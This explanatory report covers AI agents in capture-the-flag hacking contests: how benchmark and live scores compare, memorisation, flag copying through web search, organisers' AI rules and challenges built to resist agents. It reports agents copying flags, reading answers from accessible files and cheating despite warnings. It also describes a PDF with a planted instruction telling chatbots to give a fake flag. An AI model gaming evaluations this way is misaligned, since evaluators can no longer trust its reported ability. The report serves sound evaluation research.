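To build a static benchmark, researchers collect challenges from past contests and package each target so that anyone can run it. They also record the description, category and flag, so that software can run an agent and check its answer. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao and Shafique, 2024) describes an open database of this kind. *CTFusion* lists 21 challenges in that database with missing files or faulty set-ups, ten of which its researchers couldn't repair. An agent will score higher in a study that leaves out broken challenges than in one that counts them as failures.

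A model may learn published solutions, called write-ups, during training, or an agent may find them online during the test. The US testing centre CAISI treats these as separate problems because an agent can look up a solution that is newer than its training data. Answers can also leak from the test machine. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file they could access. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) describes a contest that supplied 50 benchmark challenges with their flags and relied on a rule against hardcoding them.

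### The test on five live contests

*CTFusion* makes the most direct comparison between benchmark and live results. Researchers at KAIST ran three models in two harnesses on NYU CTF Bench and in five live contests in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. Each combination of model and harness had up to three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each.

The researchers entered all six combinations through one team account to avoid filling the scoreboard with agents. A program between the agents and the contest website kept a separate record for each agent. It passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge and checked later submissions itself.

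The average solve rate was 14.4% on the benchmark and 6.3% in the live contests. The published percentages imply the following numbers of solves.

| Model and harness | NYU CTF Bench, of 180 | Live contests, of 176 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 35 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 31 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 26 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 23 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 22 | 9 |
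| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 19 | 9 |

The benchmark correctly identified the two best combinations. The other four finished within one solve of each other in the live contests, so those results can't confirm the rest of the order. Single contests were even less predictable. Claude with D-CIPHER came last on the benchmark but would have placed 90th at CubeCTF, the best of the six combinations. CubeCTF had only 16 challenges, so one or two solves could have put that combination ahead. At UIUCTF, it would have placed 535th out of the 642 teams that solved at least one challenge.

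The gap between 14.4% and 6.3% doesn't show how much the models had memorised, because the live challenges may have been harder. *CTFusion* compares difficulty using CTFtime's event weights, which are based on participation, results and votes. The live contests averaged 39.6 and the benchmark's source contests 31.6. The paper calls the two broadly comparable, but by this measure the live contests were somewhat harder. A weight also describes a whole event, so it doesn't show how many easy challenges the event had. Only one of the six combinations solved anything at SekaiCTF, but leaving that contest out raises the live average only to about 8%, so one unusually hard contest doesn't explain the gap.

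The researchers also reran D-CIPHER on the benchmark with GPT-4.1 and Gemini, this time telling the models to use no "pre-trained knowledge" about the challenge. Their combined total fell from 49 solves to 35 out of 360, or from 13.6% to 9.7%, compared with 5.4% in live contests. If the drop was entirely due to memorisation, memorisation would explain almost half of the gap between the normal benchmark rate and the live rate. The true share could be higher or lower, because a model can't reliably ignore a solution it has learned, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge.

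All three models are much weaker than current ones, so there is no good reason to halve a 2026 benchmark score to predict a live result. A model that can solve nearly everything in both settings will get almost the same score in both. General coding agents came close to that level in a live contest at BSidesSF in March 2026.

### What web search adds

The KAIST researchers then gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and required it to begin each challenge with a search, arguing that human players also start by researching the type of problem. The agent's benchmark score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In its logs, the researchers found 71 attempts to use public information about the challenges. In 63 of these, the agent copied the flag directly, and in the other eight it followed a write-up. On a challenge called 1nsayne, it installed the benchmark's software package and printed the flag from it.

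The percentages work out to 62 extra solves across the three models, so copied flags could account for the whole gain. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the agent could have solved some of those challenges without copying. In a live contest, the same searches would mostly return general techniques, since nobody should have published a solution yet.

Estimates of how often newer models copy answers vary widely. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Its review identified four cases in which a model solved a challenge by finding the answer online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, with web search available and no instruction against using it to find answers. They classed 78 of the 210 successful runs, or 37.1%, as cheating. Their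 count is higher partly because it includes any successful run in which the agent looked for a write-up or searched its own machine for the flag, even if this didn't help.

A model that looks for the answer may not need it. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 23 challenges, but only eight cleanly, meaning without signs of cheating. When Kouremetis and colleagues told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it solved 20, all cleanly. Across the 21 models with valid results under both prompts, clean solves rose from 130 to 174, while total solves barely changed, from 205 to 204. The original total therefore overstated what the models could do without cheating by about a fifth. The paper compares 205 with the original 130 clean solves for its headline claim that scores were inflated by up to five times, which makes the problem look much larger. But each model attempted each challenge only once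 under each prompt, and a clean run may still rely on a solution learned in training.

Even when a stricter prompt threatened automatic failure for cheating, eight models still cheated in successful runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models commonly search for solutions online and that staff check transcripts by hand before AISI publishes capability results.

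### Separating memorisation from difficulty

A better experiment would use two models whose training data end at different dates, without web access. Researchers would give both models one set of challenges published before both dates and another published between them. Both models could have learned solutions to the older set, but only the model with the later date could have learned solutions to the newer one.

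Suppose the later model solves 50% of the older set and 40% of the newer one. Its ten-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the newer challenges are. If the earlier model drops from 40% to 20%, the additional ten points suggest that it benefited from published solutions. Stronger and weaker models may respond differently to harder challenges, so the researchers would need several earlier models and several later ones. They should also match the two sets by the share of human teams that solved each challenge.

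Researchers could also write a new version of each old challenge, with the same kind of flaw but different code and numbers. People would need to attempt both versions to confirm that they are equally hard. Dhakal and colleagues changed only the flags in the XBOW challenges, which stops a model from reciting an old flag, but the model could still remember how to solve the challenge.

### How the benchmarks filled up

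GPT-4 solved 40 of InterCode-CTF's 100 challenges in 2023. EnIGMA solved 72 in 2024, and React&Plan solved 81 of 85 that December. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 challenges. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required a model that could read images, and one had an outdated answer. If these had counted as failures, React&Plan's score would have been 81% instead of 95%, and its lead over EnIGMA would have been 9 percentage points instead of 23. React&Plan also had five attempts at each challenge.

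Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training. On one challenge, the agent used another challenge's web address, apparently from memory, and returned the flag for that other challenge. The researchers then asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they thought could mean that the challenges were easy. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but that the improvement from better agent design was real.

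*Cybench* (2024) introduced a harder benchmark, with 40 challenges from professional-level contests. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's early score as 17.5%, or 20% with web search and a terminal that stayed open between commands. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the company's new model 92.9% on one attempt and 97.0% over ten, up from 65.4% and 79.0% for Muse Spark 1.0. On the seven hardest challenges, the one-attempt score rose from 27.5% to 76.1% between the two versions.

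Memorisation may have contributed to Muse Spark 1.1's Cybench score, since many Cybench challenges have public write-ups. The model also scored 89.9% on a separate set of 198 public and private challenges, which is some evidence of general ability. A score for the private challenges alone would be more informative, but Meta doesn't give one.

When models score near 100% on a benchmark, their scores can also hide large differences in ability. On Cybench, Meta lists GPT-5.5 at 100% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 95.0%, and these two and Muse Spark 1.1 are all within about seven points of each other. On CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks across several machines, their one-attempt scores were 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta now uses Cybench to screen models, and those that do well go on to harder tests.

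### Attempts and budgets

A one-attempt score is the average chance of solving a challenge on a single try. A ten-attempt score counts any success in ten tries, much as OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 did with twelve. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Two agents with the same score on one attempt can score very differently when they get ten attempts at each challenge. An agent that always solves the same half of a benchmark scores 50% either way, while an agent with a 50% chance on every challenge goes from 50% to 99.9%. Muse Spark 1.0 was more like the first agent. Its Cybench score rose from 65.4% on one attempt to 79.0% over ten. It would have reached almost 100% if it had had an equal chance on every challenge, so it had very little chance on about a fifth of them.

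The one-attempt score better predicts the result of a live entry that runs one agent once on each challenge. A team that runs many copies may get closer to the ten-attempt score, if it can pay for them and finish in time. The two scores can differ widely. Turtayev and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with a basic harness on InterCode-CTF, solved 26 of 85 challenges with one attempt at each and 43 with ten.

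Scores also depend on the token budget for each attempt, and a small budget can reverse the order of two models. Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.1 used about 20,000 output tokens on the median Cybench challenge and 240,000 to 360,000 on the hardest ones. When Meta recalculated the scores with a limit below about 30,000, Muse Spark 1.0 was slightly ahead, because the newer model spent longer reasoning before its first solves. AISI found that about 8% of its self-contained hacking tasks were solvable only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Its figures aren't directly comparable with Meta's, because AISI counts all the tokens a model processes, including the text it reads, and an agent may reread much of its history on every turn.

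Low budgets also affected the results in *CTFusion*. About 43% of its attempts on NYU CTF Bench ended because the agent reached the $3 limit. Another 29% stalled, for example when an agent opened a text editor that never returned control to the harness. The 14.4% average therefore partly reflects the spending limit and the harnesses.

The same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. Meta's table lists GPT-5.5 at 100% on Cybench, but the model solved only 19 of the 23 medium challenges when Kouremetis and colleagues tested it with their own harness and a 30-minute limit on each run.

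### The faults of live results

Live contests avoid most of the problem with published solutions, but they give researchers much less control. Entrants don't always record human help, and their computing budgets vary widely. An agent's final rank may also depend on when someone switched it off, as CAI's probably did at Cyber Apocalypse.

Developers also choose which contests to enter and which results to publicise. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a top-ten finish in any contest. If its developers enter ten contests, they have a 65% chance of at least one such finish, and publicising only that result would make the agent look much better than it is. Some developers publish bad results, as Anthropic did with Claude's zero solves at PlaidCTF, but nobody knows how many failed entries go unreported.

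### What a report should disclose

To compare a benchmark score with a live result, or with another benchmark score, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the date its training data end, as well as the harness and tools
- which challenges the agent faced, when they became public, how many people solved each one, and which challenges the researchers left out and why
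- whether the agent could reach the internet or any file containing the answers, what its instructions said about this, and who checked the transcripts
- the number of attempts and flag submissions allowed per challenge, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
- the limits on time, money and tokens, whether the token count includes text the model reads, and how many agents ran at once
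- every human intervention, including restarts, hints and the choice of which challenges to attempt
- how many runs crashed or stopped early, and how the score treats them
- for a live contest, the agent's start and stop times, the number of teams registered and the number with a solve, and the rules on AI use by human teams
- every contest the developers entered with the agent, including those where it did badly

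Full transcripts would let outsiders check many of these points, but publishing them carries a risk. CAISI found that its software for reviewing transcripts was better at spotting shortcuts when it had the intended solutions. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers consider sharing those solutions only on request, because a public copy could end up in the next model's training data.

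## How have organisers responded to AI agents?

In 2026, organisers tried bans, declarations of AI use, separate scoreboards and challenges built to resist automation. The rules differed so much that a "human team" on a scoreboard might be people working unaided or people submitting whatever their agents found. The automation-resistant challenges also show where organisers expected agents to fail. The few published results suggest that keeping an agent away from the target worked much better than trying to confuse it.

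### Which teams could use AI

| Contest in 2026 | AI that teams could use | How organisers checked |
|---|---|---|
| KalmarCTF | Any, with an optional scoreboard for low use | Teams declared their own use |
| RITSEC CTF | Research and secondary help, but no autonomous solving | Organisers reviewed the leading teams |
| UMassCTF, "Old Fashioned" division | Chatbots, but no autonomous agents | Honour system |
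| BYUCTF | None for solving | Organisers reviewed the leading teams |
| NorthSec | Any, if declared | Teams declared their own use |
| DEF CON qualifier | Human-led use, with a penalty for solving by AI alone | Teams declared a policy |
| DEF CON final | Any | No check needed |
| LakeCTF final | None, except machine translation | Trust |

Only BYUCTF and LakeCTF asked for human-only teams. UMassCTF encouraged players in its "Old Fashioned" division to ask chatbots questions and have them write scripts. The division had the same challenges as the regular one but no prizes, because the organisers thought prizes would tempt people to cheat. Its teams could also submit their flags in the regular division to earn CTFtime points, so the regular scoreboard may have mixed teams that ran agents with teams that avoided them.

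KalmarCTF, on 27–29 March, let teams declare that they made little use of language models. sylvie.fyi (2026), a blog by the challenges lead of RITSEC CTF, explains that the low-AI scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had no real reason to lie. Several players praised the idea in comments on CTFtime. However, teams on that scoreboard could still use some AI, and each team judged for itself whether its use was low.

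The Benevolent Bureau of Birds took over as organisers of the DEF CON CTF in 2026. Lee (이) reports that this was the first DEF CON CTF with settled rules on AI, and that the qualifier put solving by AI alone at a disadvantage, but doesn't say how large the penalty was. CloudLabs UFSCar's team, which placed 28th, openly used AI assistance and declared its policy as "HumanLedAi". The organisers dropped the restriction on solving by AI alone for the final.

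NorthSec planned to let players record AI use in two ways, according to the conference talk *Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026). They could declare it in their feedback on a challenge or have the agent report the flag through a separate connection. Apvrille, the lead organiser of the Ph0wn contest, writes in her blog post *CTFs and AI* (cryptax, 2026) that it is unclear what a team should declare if AI only "helped a bit". Both accounts appear to predate the NorthSec contest, so they can't show how many teams declared AI use.

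Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* describes a setting that lets organisers forbid, allow or require AI. The setting controls the connection between agents and the contest platform, but it can't detect whether a player has a chatbot open, so an event with AI switched off isn't necessarily human-only.

### What enforcement found

The best-documented attempt to police a ban was at RITSEC CTF, which students at the Rochester Institute of Technology ran on 3–5 April. Its rules prohibited autonomous solving but allowed AI for research or as a "secondary tool". The challenges lead interpreted the ban more broadly, allowing players to ask a model to explain a general concept but not to give it a challenge's files or anything derived from them. Someone who asked a chatbot about a few lines of a challenge's code could reasonably have thought the written rule permitted it.

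RITSEC's organisers looked for suspiciously fast solves and asked teams to explain their solutions, but most disqualifications came from the made-up flags that agents produce when they get stuck. These flags are more likely to expose an agent that failed a challenge than one that solved it. They also show that agents were still failing some of the challenges.

The organisers disqualified just over 100 of around 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 entrants from CTFtime's top 50. Some teams were disqualified because a few members broke the rules and lied to their teammates about it, so the 78% disqualification rate among top teams doesn't show how many elite players relied on AI. Still, if the organisers hadn't policed the contest, the scoreboard for the same teams would have been a very poor record of unaided human skill.

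The organisers checked mainly the top of the scoreboard, so the overall rate of about 13% is probably too low. The final standings on CTFtime (2026) still include four teams whose names begin with "codex", all between 178th and 252nd place. Two of the names end in ten-digit numbers. As computer timestamps, these fall about 28 and 29 hours into the contest, so a script probably registered those accounts. The names don't prove that agents played, but the teams finished far below the places that the organisers reviewed.

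Checks can also catch honest teams. Suppose 200 of 800 teams use AI, and the organisers catch half of them but wrongly accuse 2% of the rest. They will disqualify 100 teams correctly and 12 by mistake, so about one disqualification in nine will be wrong. At RITSEC, about twenty teams appealed and one succeeded, WombatWarfare, which finished fourth. The low success rate is only weak evidence that the checks were accurate, because the organisers were reviewing their own decisions and most disqualified teams didn't appeal.

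Two of the disqualified teams appeared to belong to AI companies. According to sylvie.fyi, Anthropic staff ran one, and the other team said it was from the Chinese company Z.ai. The challenges lead objected to companies breaking a small university event's rules to test their models on its scoreboard. The lead says someone from Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new guardrails.

Players disagreed sharply about the enforcement. In the ratings on CTFtime (2026), many gave the event the highest or lowest possible score. Supporters praised the organisers for removing teams that relied on agents, while critics complained of vague rules and said that half the scoreboard had been banned. The organisers banned far fewer than half of all teams, but more than half of the top-ranked ones.

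In camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), an organiser of BYUCTF, a contest at Brigham Young University, says the event was meant to be completely free of AI. The 65 bans were for all kinds of cheating, so the total doesn't measure AI use alone. The most common kind the organisers detected was registering a second team to get around submission limits, and AI use was often hard to prove. In most cases, they banned a whole team for what one member had done.

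LakeCTF banned LLMs but didn't try to enforce the ban. *The no-LLM policy* argues that nobody can fully enforce such a rule while players use their own computers, and that contests have always relied on trust to prevent flag sharing. The organisers rejected partial limits, such as allowing only free models, because a complete ban is clearer and free models may soon be able to solve the same challenges as paid ones.

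Another organiser, cryptax, lists about forty possible checks, from requiring written solutions to watching players' screens, and gives a drawback for nearly all of them. Some depend on players' honesty, others cost too much or work only on site, and a rule against very fast solves could punish an exceptional player. A team's place on a 2026 scoreboard can therefore show that organisers found no evidence of prohibited AI use, but not that the team used none.

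### Challenges built to resist agents

The finals of TISC, a Singapore contest, took place at DEF CON Singapore in April, with 50 players, five challenges and six hours on site. The organisers told one finalist that they had put a lot of effort into making the challenges hard for language models (*TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*, 2026). In one challenge, each player received a small wireless device running a customised chat protocol over Bluetooth and had to break into an administrative system that used the protocol. Another involved a Windows kiosk, where players had only seven minutes per attempt and couldn't bring their own devices to the machine.

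The finalist solved three and a half challenges and came tenth, so the set was evidently hard for most of the field. But the result doesn't show which challenges an agent could have solved. The finalist was using Claude Code, which began refusing exploit work with the Opus model. An agent could therefore have failed a challenge because of its provider's safeguards, even if the model could have solved it. The finalist later learned that some players in the security industry had access to an unblocked version, so the ranking also reflected who had access to which model.

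Ph0wn, a French contest with about 200 players, has published more about what failed. Its organisers wanted a beginners' challenge, Rogue Wave, to defeat players who just pasted it into a chatbot. The flag was hidden in messages from a boat's sensors. One message ended with the bytes 70 68 30 77, which spell "ph0w", and the next had a byte that numbered the message, then 6E 7B, which spell "n{". Players only had to remove the numbering and join the remaining text.

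The organisers put the messages in a PDF with a hidden instruction that told any AI to help the player learn and, if pressed for a flag, to give a fake one. This fooled chatbots in December 2025, but the organisers expected newer models to ignore it by the contest in March, so they dropped the idea. Later tests supported their decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own still didn't reveal the real flag, but the same model in a harness with CTF tools found it in 20 minutes, and Sonnet 4.6 in that harness found it in four.

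RITSEC's challenges lead had also decided against hidden instructions because competent agents would no longer fall for them. Organisers at the Insomni'hack contest tried something similar but misspelled the name of the file meant to mislead agents.

Ph0wn's hardware challenges resisted AI less than its organisers had hoped. The organisers had too few devices for 200 players, so they often supplied simulators or copies of the devices' software, which players could give to their agents. One team solved a challenge called Pico Bank without understanding it, by using AI to find a vulnerability that the organisers hadn't intended. Retro-computing challenges resisted AI when the machines were offline, but an online version in an earlier teaser event did not. The offline machines apparently resisted AI more because agents couldn't access them than because the technology was old.

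Apvrille and Cauquil also count open-source intelligence among the good surprises at Ph0wn. One such challenge included a false lead, which the organisers saw being followed on a player's laptop, although it didn't affect every team. The BYUCTF organiser also considers the category a partial exception to AI's success, and a player at BSidesSF found that agents missed a few of these challenges.

cryptax adds reverse engineering and binary exploitation to the resistant categories, which conflicts with the reports from DiceCTF. The players' tools may explain the difference, since fewer than 30% of those who answered Ph0wn's survey had a paid AI account. Organisers also disagree about other supposed weaknesses. Apvrille thinks AI is usually better than people at guessing, whereas experienced players told Include Security that guessing games were especially hard for it. She also sees some promise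 in challenges about making a program as small as possible, but OtterSec considers these doomed because models are good at improving a solution step by step.

### Contests that assume players will use AI

Some organisers now allow agents. In *The Fine Print*, its rules for a contest at DEF CON in 2026, OWASP encourages players to use AI to find and repair weaknesses. AI Village's *HalCTF*, the agents-only event, routes every agent's requests through a central model service. This could reduce the advantage of teams that can afford more model use, depending on how the service divides its capacity.

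The International Capture the Flag competition (iCTF), for school and university students, introduced challenges about AI agents in March 2026. Its organiser, ACTION Institute (2026), describes them as a response to the growing role of autonomous agents in security work. It says they made up 16 of the 39 challenges in the high-school division, where teams submitted 310 flags in total. That total covers all 39 challenges, so it doesn't show whether students found the new ones harder or learned more from them.

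Cauquil designed a puzzle that players could solve with AI but not instantly. They had to reconstruct blocks of data in an image file, either by brute force or with a faster method that works from both ends of the problem. Players reported roughly these times:

| Method | Time to solve |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 3 to 4 hours |
| Person whose AI allowance ran out | 2 to 3 hours |
| AI alone | 30 to 45 minutes |
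| AI with human guidance | 15 to 20 minutes |

Human guidance roughly halved the time the AI took, so people who understood the problem still had an advantage. But these are informal reports from an unstated number of players, and one player complained that the puzzle was too easy because a model had solved it alone.

OtterSec wants to replace the all-or-nothing flag with scores that depend on how well each team's solution performs. Its example is a shooting game in which teams had to work out how it communicated with its server, then build cheats and bots to beat one another. Two teams with equally good agents could still choose different tactics. The challenge's author thought the scoreboard reflected each team's effort well, but could not see how to apply the format to cryptography, web or binary exploitation. KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have tried the simpler change of steepening the scoring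 curve, so that one challenge only people can solve may outweigh many that agents can solve. This stops working once agents can solve that challenge too.

### The dispute over AI and separate divisions

Many organisers object that agents harm learning. Before agents, a beginner tried a challenge, got stuck, read someone else's solution and did better next time. OtterSec argues that AI breaks this cycle by supplying the solution during the contest, when a team has a strong incentive to use it. A beginner who practises by hand may improve for months without rising on the scoreboard. LakeCTF's organisers point out that challenge authors also lose a reason to write challenges if players hand them straight to a model.

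There is some evidence that scores now reveal less about players. In *Skill or Shortcut*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon's contest platform. They found that scores had bunched together and players were solving challenges faster. These changes began in 2023, accelerated through 2026 and no longer fitted earlier variation. This is good evidence that the way people play has changed, but it doesn't directly measure learning, because a player could solve a challenge quickly with AI and still study the solution afterwards.

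Other players regard building and directing agents as a skill in itself. Ph0wn's survey offers some support for this view. One team reported that AI had solved a challenge automatically, while three said it hadn't helped at all on the same challenge, so a team's set-up and prompts seem to matter. Of the respondents, 20% called AI a new way of solving challenges that requires different skills, 30% just wanted to win, and 30% wanted to learn from a few challenges with or without AI. About 10% said that easy AI solves ruined their fun, and another 10% didn't use AI.

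Apvrille's conclusion that 80% of players see no issue with AI goes too far, because someone who wants to learn "with or without AI" may still dislike competing against agents. People who had already given up on contests because of AI also wouldn't have been there to answer. Players at LakeCTF's final told EPFL that they enjoyed the ban on AI, but they had chosen to enter a contest without it, so they don't represent players in general either.

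Separate divisions are an attempt to serve both teams that use AI agents and teams that don't. UMassCTF's organisers say that some teams use agents reluctantly because they don't want to fall behind, and a second scoreboard lets those teams compete without them. The main difficulty is that prizes in the human division give teams a reason to cheat, but without prizes that division may seem less important than the one with agents. LakeCTF's organisers would instead accept some contests banning AI and others allowing it. That would make each scoreboard easier to interpret, provided that players followed the rules.

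Harder or more obscure challenges could make contests worse for people. OtterSec says that trying to write challenges faster than models improve makes contests less fun for everyone. Beginners would suffer first, since a challenge hard enough to stop a current agent is probably far too hard for them. Experienced players can dislike obscure puzzles too, as CloudLabs did when it complained about night-owl. Apvrille and Cauquil are more positive about niche subjects, which give people something new to learn.

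Unusual challenges can still be easy to understand. At LakeCTF's final, players competed at the arcade game *Mortal Kombat* and used a piece of string to retrieve a plastic duck from a children's pool. A software agent can't do these tasks without a body. But only ten teams could take part, and physical tasks like these aren't practical for a contest with hundreds of online teams.
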